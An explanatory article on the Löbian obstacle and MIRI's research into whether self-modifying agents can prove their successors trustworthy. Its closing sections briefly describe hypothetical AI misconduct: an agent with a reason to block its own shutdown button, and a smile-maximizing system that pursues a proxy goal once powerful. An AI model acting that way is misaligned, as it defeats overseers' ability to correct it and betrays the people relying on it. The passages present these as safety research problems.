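# The Löbian obstacle: MIRI's use of a simplified logic problem to study self-modifying AI

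## How Löb's theorem stops an agent from trusting its successor

The Löbian obstacle is a result in mathematical logic about computer programs that build or rewrite other programs. It concerns an agent that takes an action if and only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. In the most obvious set-up, such an agent cannot approve building a second agent that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the theorem behind it in 1955. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described the obstacle and some partial ways round it. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California.

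Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It took its present name in 2013 as it turned to technical research. One reader of the paper's announcement noticed the change, writing that a year earlier the organisation had seemed to be stalling and spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction and popular science books. MIRI was worried about an AI system that people build with modest abilities and that then improves itself. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research programme at the time, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that such a system's effect on the world depends entirely on how correctly the original version reasons about its own rewrites. If an error changes the goal at the tenth rewrite, every later and more capable version pursues the wrong goal.

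When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky justified modelling the agent as a theorem prover by pointing to accumulated risk. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives a thousand rewrites is only about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some such risk. A proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, even the thousandth proved rewrite adds no new risk. Yudkowsky added that early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, an environment regular enough for proofs to apply.

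The paper calls the behaviour it looks for "tiling". A tiling agent's decision rule approves building agents with the same rule and goals, so the pattern can repeat without end, like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still uses the word, and applies it to any property that agents maintain over time. Throughout this work, an agent "approves" or "trusts" a successor only in the narrow sense that it finds the proof its rule requires.

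### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory T is a fixed set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. "T proves X" means that a finite chain of permitted steps leads from the axioms of T to the sentence X. A computer can check any such chain.

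Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to encode sentences and proofs as numbers. Under such a code, "T proves X" is a sentence about numbers, and T can prove theorems about it. Logicians write this sentence as □X. It obeys three laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Löb conditions. If T proves X, then T also proves □X. T proves that □(X → Y) and □X together imply □Y. And T proves that □X implies □□X.

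T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, then T does not prove its own consistency, written ¬□(0 = 1), even though that sentence may be true.

The soundness principle for T states that for every sentence X, if T proves X, then X is true, written □X → X. Anyone who relies on T for mathematics already accepts this principle, but T cannot prove every instance of it. When X is 0 = 1, the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to the statement that T is consistent, which T cannot prove, by Gödel's theorem.

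One might still hope that T could prove the principle for most sentences and fail only on odd ones like 0 = 1. Löb's theorem removes the hope:

*If T proves □X → X, then T proves X.*

So T proves "if X is provable, X is true" only when it already proves X, which the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. This limit applies even when X is true. For example, a strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in large enough collections, is true but has no proof in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot even prove that the strengthened form would be true if Peano arithmetic proved it.

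Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. The proof below is from Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, with the fourth step written out more fully.

1. Suppose that T proves □X → X.
2. Then T proves the same thing turned round: ¬X → ¬□X.
3. Add ¬X to T as a new axiom and call the enlarged theory T*. By step 2, T* proves ¬□X, the statement that T does not prove X.
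4. T proves X exactly when T* is inconsistent, because deriving a contradiction from ¬X is a way of proving X. This is an elementary fact about proofs, and T* can prove it. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent.
6. The axioms of T therefore contradict ¬X, which means that T proves X.

MIRI cited Löb's theorem so often in its papers that it published a primer, Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), to explain why. LaVictoire's short answer was that the theorem shows the basic form of the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

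### The parent's missing step

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a parent agent, a goal G, and a theory T that includes arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings. The parent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves G. One action it can take is to build a successor, which will choose its own actions by the same rule, using the same T.

The parent must prove in T that building the successor achieves G, as it must for any other action. The natural argument has three steps.

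1. The parent reads the successor's code. The code lets the successor take an action b only after it has found a proof in T that b achieves G. T can prove this much, since it is a plain fact about a program.
2. If T proves that b achieves G, then b does achieve G.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does achieves G, and the parent may build it.

(The successor may also find no proof and do nothing. The parent needs a separate guarantee that idleness does no harm, and the model assumes one.)

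The argument breaks at step 2, which is the soundness principle for T restricted to sentences of the form "b achieves G". The parent has to prove this principle inside T, and because it doesn't know which b the successor will choose, it has to prove it for every b on the list. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G" only if T already proves that b achieves G. The parent could therefore approve the successor by this argument only if T already proved that every available action achieves G, including the harmful ones. Such a theory would be false in any world where the choice of action affects whether G is achieved, and a parent relying on it would need no rule for choosing.

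The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, also argued that the difficulty arises because the parent must affirm, in advance and in general, any judgement the second agent might make. Accepting one particular judgement is comparatively easy.

The obstacle also arises when a goal can be met to varying degrees. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) rebuilt the model with expected utility, which scores an action by how good its likely results are. Their agent has a cautious default, such as doing nothing, called the fallback policy. A second, clever but not fully trusted component proposes an alternative meant to be better and must supply a proof in T that it scores at least as high as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and acts on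 the proposal only if the proof is valid.

A human designer can see that this agent does no worse than its fallback, provided that the theorems of T are true. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to justify a successor of the same design by the same reasoning. They let it assume that the rewrite will install the successor as described and that the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old one. The agent can then complete the proof if T also proves its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, T could do so only if it already proved that every action, after every possible observation, scores at least as high as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

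### A greenhouse with two valves

A small example shows the failure. A machine looks after a greenhouse, and its goal is for the plants to be alive tomorrow. It can open a water valve or a bleach valve. If it opens neither, a gardener waters the plants by hand. Let W be the sentence "opening the water valve keeps the plants alive" and B the sentence "opening the bleach valve keeps the plants alive". T includes enough facts about plants to prove both W and ¬B.

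The parent is considering a successor that will open a valve only after finding a proof in T that doing so keeps the plants alive. For the water valve, the parent needs to prove □W → W, which is easy because T already proves W.

For the bleach valve, the parent needs to prove □B → B. Because T proves ¬B, it can prove this sentence only by proving ¬□B, which states that T has no proof of B. T can also prove that it proves ¬B, so a proof of B would make T inconsistent. Conversely, if T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including B. "T does not prove B" is therefore equivalent, inside T, to "T is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove this.

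So the parent cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that bleach is good for plants, even though the parent has a proof that bleach kills them and can see that the successor could find the same proof. The gardener accepts that T is consistent and therefore concludes that the bleach valve will stay shut. The parent may use only what T proves, and T does not prove that conclusion.

### Why the parent cannot run the successor and look

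With two valves, the parent could avoid the problem by running the successor's search itself. It would see that the search finds the proof of W first, and so establish by computation that the successor will open the water valve. T proves W, so the parent has its proof and can build the successor. It doesn't need to appeal to soundness, because it has dealt with one known action instead of all possible ones.

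The method fails when the successor is supposed to be an improvement. To foresee what the successor will do in every situation, the parent must perform all of the successor's computation as well as its own. The parent therefore has to be larger than the successor, and agents built this way would shrink with each generation. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent could check its successor's choice in every scenario, the successor would not be any smarter, because the parent would already know those choices.

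Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor whose particular actions one cannot predict, and which one must therefore trust on general grounds. In the logical model, the principle restricts the parent's proofs. The parent may prove claims about all of the successor's actions together, for instance that its motors move only after a valid proof, but it may not start from a list of what the successor will do.

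People already reason this way about machines. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have predicted its exact moves, but they had good reason to expect the moves to aim at winning. The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* applies the same reasoning to a chess program that can model itself. The program cannot know beforehand what it will think, but it would not spend another minute thinking if it expected the extra thought to aim at losing. Some systems require more of this general reasoning than others. Soares and Fallenstein contrasted a military drone, which existing verification methods might show to obey its rules of engagement, with an artificial general that must run a whole war and will devise strategies nobody listed.

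Proof suits this kind of reasoning because a single proof can cover infinitely many cases. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), another MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares called proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

### How far the result reaches

The obstacle limits what the parent can prove, and gives no reason to think the successor is dangerous. If the theorems of T are true, every action the successor takes does achieve G, which is what the parent was trying to prove. Fallenstein and Soares therefore described the obstacle as blocking even clearly safe rewrites. The parent can still approve a successor whose actions it can work out individually, as in the greenhouse, or one that reasons from a suitably weaker theory, though this second option loses more proving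 power with each generation.

Within the model, the obstacle also affects an agent that leaves its code alone. Fallenstein and Soares treated this as a special case of rewriting the code, in which the new version is identical to the old. An agent deciding whether to carry on unchanged until tomorrow therefore has to justify trusting tomorrow's agent, and its reasoning lacks the same step.

They found the same problem in the Gödel machine, an earlier design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is better than waiting. Such a machine cannot prove the consistency of a new version that checks proofs with the same theory. It also has difficulty proving that any rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current program, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and a checker using an inconsistent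 theory would accept any plan, possibly including the best one.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of requiring proof, though Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious, reporting that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over into early attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences.

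For an agent that does insist on proof, adding the soundness principle for T to its axioms doesn't remove the obstacle. The new, stronger theory proves that T is sound, but the agent now reasons from that theory, and Löb's theorem applies to it as it did to T.

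## Ways around the obstacle and what each one costs

The simplest way around the obstacle is to have each successor reason from a weaker theory than its parent does. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Adding the soundness principle for T0 as a new axiom gives a stronger theory, T1. Adding the soundness principle for T1 gives T2, and this step can be repeated any number of times. Each theory after T0 proves that the one just before it is sound.

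Suppose the greenhouse machine starts three levels up.

1. The first machine acts on proofs in T3. T3 proves that whatever T2 proves is true, which supplies the missing step for a successor that acts on proofs in T2. In particular, T3 proves that T2 contains no proof that bleach keeps the plants alive. The machine builds the successor.
2. The second machine uses T2 and, by the same argument, approves a successor that uses T1.
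3. The third machine uses T1 and approves a successor that uses T0.
4. The fourth machine uses T0, the bottom of the tower. It can work the valves, but it cannot approve a successor.

The line of successors ends after three rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares started their example at T7 and got seven rewrites, so a taller tower only postpones the end. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) point out that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman had studied towers that continue past every finite level. An agent on one of those infinite levels still has to choose a lower level for its successor, and any such descent reaches the bottom in finitely many steps.

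In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked anonymous reviewers to assess three MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. One reviewer argued that a large finite depth is good enough, since agents could produce new agents to any finite depth if their designers kept adding soundness axioms. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, granted that this helps "in a sense". But MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves, not to get a particular arithmetical agent running. The symptoms were easy to treat one at a time, and MIRI wanted to use them to find the "underlying ailment". The reviewer also suggested a modular agent that improves one component at a time while keeping some weak properties fixed. Soares answered that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it did not help.

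This is a concession on the technical point, since an agent that expects a million rewrites can start at level one million. Soares's defence of the choice of problem depends on whether the gap matters for agents that do not rely on proofs.

### The procrastination paradox

An endless line of successors needs an endless supply of theories. The most direct attempt uses a single theory whose axioms include its own soundness principle. Logicians can write down such a theory, but it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

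Fallenstein and Soares tell a story that shows, without formal logic, what goes wrong. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it may wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. MIRI calls this the procrastination paradox.

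An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle stops it from proving that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that any good solution to the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

One partial solution in the 2013 tiling paper uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Marcello Herreshoff, the paper's second author, found the sequence, which MIRI's researchers called the waterfall. Each generation of the agent uses the next theory in the sequence, so the agent never reaches a last one. However, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, reports that the waterfall agent procrastinates forever as a direct result of trusting its successors. The theories are consistent, but they prove some false sentences. For example, a theory can prove that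 someone will eventually press a button even if no one ever does, and remain consistent because no single day's events refute the claim.

### Settling for consistency

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a more modest sequence, in which every theory is sound but proves only that the next one is consistent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes the sequence.

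The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians believe to be consistent but which cannot prove their own consistency. Theory number n consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom: if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory number n + 1 is consistent. For any particular n, a computer can check that n encodes no such proof. Theory n can prove the same fact, so it proves theory n + 1 consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The sequence avoids Gödel's theorem because of this limitation. If ZFC did contain a contradiction, the sequence would be a finite tower ending at the number that encodes the proof of it.

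If the parent has proved that its successor's theory is consistent, it can trust the successor's proofs for goals of the form "X never happens". Suppose the theory proved that X never happens, and X then happened on day 50. Assuming the world is computable, the theory could also prove by simple calculation that X happens on day 50, which would make it inconsistent. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". The argument does not cover "the button gets pressed eventually", which has a different logical form, so the consistency proof does not justify relying on the successor for that goal.

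The restriction is milder than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that adds up rewards over an endless future and gives later rewards less weight. For this agent, "This plan scores at least as high as the fallback" can be restated in the permitted form as "The plan never falls so far behind that even the highest possible rewards from then on could not close the gap."

The agent faces two other problems. It has to move to a new theory at every step, even when it has no other reason to change, and *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls it undesirable for an agent to want a rewrite every time it examines its own code. Each theory also proves slightly less than the one before. Fallenstein showed that this loss is small in one sense, because from some point on all the theories have the same strength on a standard scale logicians use to compare theories.

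### One theory for every generation

The 2013 tiling paper also proposed parametric polymorphism, which MIRI later renamed model polymorphism. It lets every generation keep the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its special axiom is that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory itself proves is true once κ is replaced by κ − 1.

For any fixed value of κ, this is the same as the finite tower, with κ as the number of levels left. The agent never learns the value of κ, so its proofs must work for every value. It tries to prove that its goal will hold for κ more steps. If its successor proves the same sentence, the agent can trust that the goal will hold for κ − 1 steps starting tomorrow, and today's step brings the total to κ. The button also gets pressed. However, the agent can rely on its successor only if κ is greater than zero,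 which it cannot prove.

An agent of this kind is willing to leave its own code alone, unlike the waterfall agents. Yudkowsky objected that it passes this test only on a technicality, since it trusts later versions of itself merely because they come later. It fails another test, described in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, in which it faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself that has already worked through the same decision and acted. Doing what the copy did would save effort, but the agent can't justify this because it trusts copies about future decisions but not the present one.

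A similar difficulty affects memory. An agent that wrote "I have proved X" in a notebook last week can conclude today that X is provable, but not that X is true. Nik Weaver suggested that an agent should be willing to act on "X is provable", or on "it is provable that X is provable", as it would act on X. This solves the memory problem but not the original obstacle.

### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

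Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They built on earlier work that had described HOL4's logic within itself. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file.

If every update has to keep the old proof checker, the designers need to establish only once that the statements it accepts as proved are true. The problem is harder if an update can also change the replacement mechanism, because each version must then trust proofs about later versions, which will trust proofs about versions later still.

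The trust comes from assuming that strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove that any set has one. Assuming one such cardinal lets HOL4 prove that the theorems of its ordinary logic are true. Assuming several, each larger than the last, lets it prove the same of theorems whose proofs assume one fewer. This is the finite tower again, with cardinals as its levels, and Fallenstein and Kumar get past it by leaving the number of cardinals unspecified.

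An update requires a proof that, for every t, if there are t such cardinals, the new version and its descendants behave safely for t updates. From that proof, the running system may conclude only that they behave safely for t updates if there are t + 1 cardinals. But installing the new version counts as one update, so the running system is safe for t + 1 updates if the new version is safe for t. The running system therefore needs only t + 1 cardinals for t + 1 updates, and the next version can repeat the argument.

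This approach requires an assumption far beyond ordinary mathematics, that for every t there are t such cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that the assumption holds in some model if a Mahlo cardinal exists, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists study. They left an actual self-modifying system to future work. A year later Soares reported that the follow-on project, led by Kumar, was going slowly because HOL4 itself needed development. MIRI hoped to push people who verify software towards tools that can handle programs that change, and Soares said that building AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

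*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming-language interpreter that a running program may modify, provided that each change comes with a proof, checked by the theorem prover Lean, that existing programs keep their meaning. One accepted change treats an expression as multiplication when it has a number where a function should be, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Lean rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Lean itself stays fixed and trusted, so the system never has to prove Lean sound. The paper does not mention the Löbian obstacle, and it lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

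### Replacing certainty with probability

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013), in *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic*, tried to get around the obstacle by giving up certainty. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so they asked whether a reasoner could at least describe the probabilities it assigns to those sentences.

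A reasoner that knows its own probabilities exactly runs into a paradox. Let H be the sentence "the reasoner gives H a probability below one half". If the reasoner gives H a probability below one half, it knows that H is true and should give it probability 1. If it gives H a probability of one half or more, it knows that H is false and should give it probability 0.

"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" allows the reasoner to know its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. If a < P(φ) < b, then the reasoner assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b". It can then give a probability of exactly one half to H, the sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below one half. The reasoner knows that this probability is within any given margin of one half, but not whether it is slightly below. The paper proves that a probability assignment with this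 property exists for any consistent theory of the right kind, but the proof gives no way to compute it.

The reasoner still procrastinates. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the button argument applies to it in almost the same form as to proof-based agents. This is some of the best evidence that at least one difficulty found through the obstacle is a problem for self-trust in general, not just for formal proof.

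*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) moved further away from proof and achieved more. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it does more computation. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market where a ticket on a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits.

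Many properties follow from this one condition, including some about trust. In the limit, if the reasoner assumes that its later self will give a sentence a probability above 70 per cent, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 70 per cent. It also becomes confident that its axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any given computable length. It learns both kinds of trust by induction, so Löb's theorem does not prevent them.

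These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no set time by which they take effect. Demski and colleagues point out that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything. The trust is also limited to beliefs and does not yet extend to choosing actions or approving successors.

By Soares's account, *Logical Induction* grew out of two earlier MIRI papers on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but that nobody has had time to work out. One paper gave a method that respects logical relations, such as the fact that two particular sentences cannot both be true. The other gave a method that learns patterns, such as the apparently equal frequency of each digit in π. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and *Logical Induction* came from attempts to combine them. Soares also listed avoiding self-referential paradoxes among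 its aims, so the obstacle was part of the motive, though the method came from the earlier work.

### A use for Löb's theorem in game theory

One by-product of this work is a helpful use of Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Neither seems able to cooperate first, because each program's cooperation depends on the other's.

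Let X be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If X has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "if X is provable, X is true". It then proves X by Löb's theorem, so the programs cooperate.

The argument assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem that tracks proof length. Programs with a limited search therefore also cooperate, as long as the limit is high enough. They need not be identical, and if their proof system is sound, they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. The result came from MIRI's long study of Löb's theorem, but it doesn't help a parent approve a successor.

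### Tiling without proofs

A tiling result for agents that maximise expected utility did not come until March 2025, when Demski and colleagues presented one as a set of mathematical sketches. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its current situation.

A thought experiment shows why this matters for tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks an agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An ordinary agent that sees heads refuses to pay, since it would now get nothing in return. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays on heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

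Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. Under that assumption, for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and scores the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance does not have to trust anyone, so the approach ignores the Vingean principle.

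The agent in the later theorems chooses one response at a time, so it can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that plans all its responses at once. The second theorem assumes that such traps don't occur, and Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to derive.

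The third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will produce. It needs five assumptions:

- **Fairness:** rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as having had the new response all along.
- **Limited self-modification:** each rewrite changes the response to a single observation and cannot force further rewrites.
- **Coordination:** the agent is certain that its best response to one observation stays best when it also picks its best response to another.
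- **Self-knowledge:** the agent is certain that it follows its decision rule.
- **Faith in its own maximising:** the agent expects an action that it knows only as "the best one" to score at least as well as the best action it could name.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also needs a probability distribution that can reason about itself, the problem that Christiano and his coauthors took up in 2013. It shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change, so the agent may still change when indifferent.

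The obstacle does not arise in these proofs, because the agents do not act on proofs. The question and the Vingean principle both come from the 2013 paper. Demski and colleagues want to rebuild the result on *Logical Induction* to make it more realistic, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which are a logical inductor's least accurate. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues call the version of the decision theory it did produce "not a very good one". They list further conditions that they conjecture would be enough for such a theorem.

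## Why MIRI thought a simplified logical problem was worth studying

MIRI's researchers did not expect a real AI system to prove that its actions would turn out well. Their case for working on the obstacle anyway rests on three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Real self-modifying AI systems will run into the obstacle, or something much like it.
2. The obstacle is a symptom of a wider gap, because nobody has a good theory of how a reasoner can justify trusting its own reasoning.
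3. The obstacle is a clearly stated problem, so people outside MIRI can start work on it.

Different evidence would count against each claim. The prediction about real systems would fail if developers built systems that rewrote themselves many times and kept their goals without using anything like a proof. The claim about a wider gap would be weaker if the difficulties vanished once probability replaced proof. The evidence so far is mixed. The procrastination paradox still arises with probability, but the reasoner in *Logical Induction* learns to trust its later beliefs without relying on Löb's theorem. The claim about a starting place would fail if few outsiders took up the problem, or if those who did learned only about the formalism.

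Yudkowsky was confident that the obstacle was a good place to start, hoped that it pointed to a wider gap, and doubted that real systems would encounter it. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post announcing the tiling paper, one reader thought MIRI believed that nobody could build a Friendly AI without solving the Löb problem. (Friendly AI was MIRI's name for an AI with goals that are good for humanity.) Yudkowsky replied that, by default, the problem would not have troubled anyone who could build one. He added that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the problem brought anyone closer to building one.

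Benja Fallenstein came closer to predicting that real systems would face the obstacle. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, she said that a realistic Friendly AI would probably still have components that do logical reasoning or something very like it. She also pointed out that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem on truth and Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Similar arguments apply to simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning, so she thought the problem was unlikely to go away by itself.

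### The meeting of October 2013

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI in May 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. His essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, came out a year before the tiling paper and was not about the Löbian obstacle. He argued that an AI set to maximise even a supposedly safe goal would be extremely dangerous. He thought the institute neglected "tool" AI, which, like Google Maps, calculates and displays a plan that a person can then decide whether to follow. He also complained that the institute spent little of its time on AI or on theory. One commenter on the tiling paper quoted this complaint and thought the new papers went a fair way towards answering it.

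On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who shared some of Karnofsky's doubts, joined them. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. All five approved the summary of their disagreements that MIRI (2014) published. The 62-page transcript released with it is edited and partly paraphrased, so its wording may not be exact.

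Steinhardt said that one way to make progress on a long-term problem is to find a difficulty that any solution will probably have to face, and he gave the Löbian obstacle as an example. Yudkowsky replied that the obstacle wasn't an example of this. He cared about it because it was "crisp enough that other people can work on". The obstacle might never arise in the eventual theory of AI, he said, or it might have a simple solution that nobody had thought of.

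Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that the obstacle was not a big one. He mistakenly took this to mean that it was a small barrier MIRI expected to overcome, not that it might be no barrier at all. He later added a note to the transcript saying that his remarks were attempts to understand Yudkowsky's view and did not express his own beliefs, so he was not predicting that real systems would meet the obstacle.

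Yudkowsky then said how much various kinds of failure would surprise him. He called it "probable in the first place" that the obstacle would turn out to be irrelevant, and "kind of sad but still plausible" that the work would teach nothing about how systems reason about themselves. He thought it much less likely, though possible, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He would be astonished only if the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, was the wrong thing to worry about.

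Although the Löbian obstacle was probably irrelevant, Yudkowsky thought it was worth so much effort because well-stated problems were scarce. He knew of other things that nobody could do even with infinite computing power, but none that he could state as clearly. He estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle had been about half the work of solving it. Amodei thought MIRI was wrong to polish problems in this way, since academics who understood a problem described in plain English would formalise it themselves. Steinhardt agreed that a description was enough, but expected MIRI's method to attract more people because it offered them a nearly finished paper.

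Yudkowsky also proposed the problem of designing a self-modifying agent that keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads a 0 or a 1 and must stop when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine, not of an agent with goals. An agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the button. After a long exchange, Steinhardt understood the problem but thought researchers should solve others first. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's view that stating such problems is hard, but it doesn't show that the problems easiest to state are most worth solving. Steinhardt said he was much more excited about how an AI could learn what people want than about the Löbian obstacle.

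Muehlhauser favoured technical research because he thought that nobody else would do it, that it would attract abler people than strategy research had, and that academics took it more seriously. These reasons also had little to do with whether real systems would meet the obstacle. Karnofsky doubted that any team Yudkowsky trained could solve the larger problem, which he thought needed a field on the scale of string theory.

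### Why testing might not be enough

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, set out the fullest case for the method in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). MIRI looked for problems that it could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with vast computing power and a very simple goal. It kept those that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that people had to solve before they could safely leave the rest to machines. Soares expected little argument about these filters, but thought it was controversial to claim that this way of finding problems leads to safer AI whatever the AI's design. He defended that claim in four steps.

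Soares's first premise is that testing is essential but cannot by itself make a very powerful system safe. His example is an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002. They used a search program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design had no oscillator of the usual kind, but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio signals.

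Steinhardt and Amodei had already questioned this premise at the 2013 meeting. Amodei said everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, and that the question was whether this called for stronger formal guarantees or a move towards statistical ones. Steinhardt favoured statistical methods, which he thought could be very robust without strong assumptions. He thought logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

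Yudkowsky replied that a statistical guarantee covers only cases like the ones tested. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel whose contents don't change, he would trust the next draw, but a system that becomes far more intelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He described an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so its programmers, who see it succeed 10,000 times, mistakenly conclude that its goal is to make people happy. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it does that instead.

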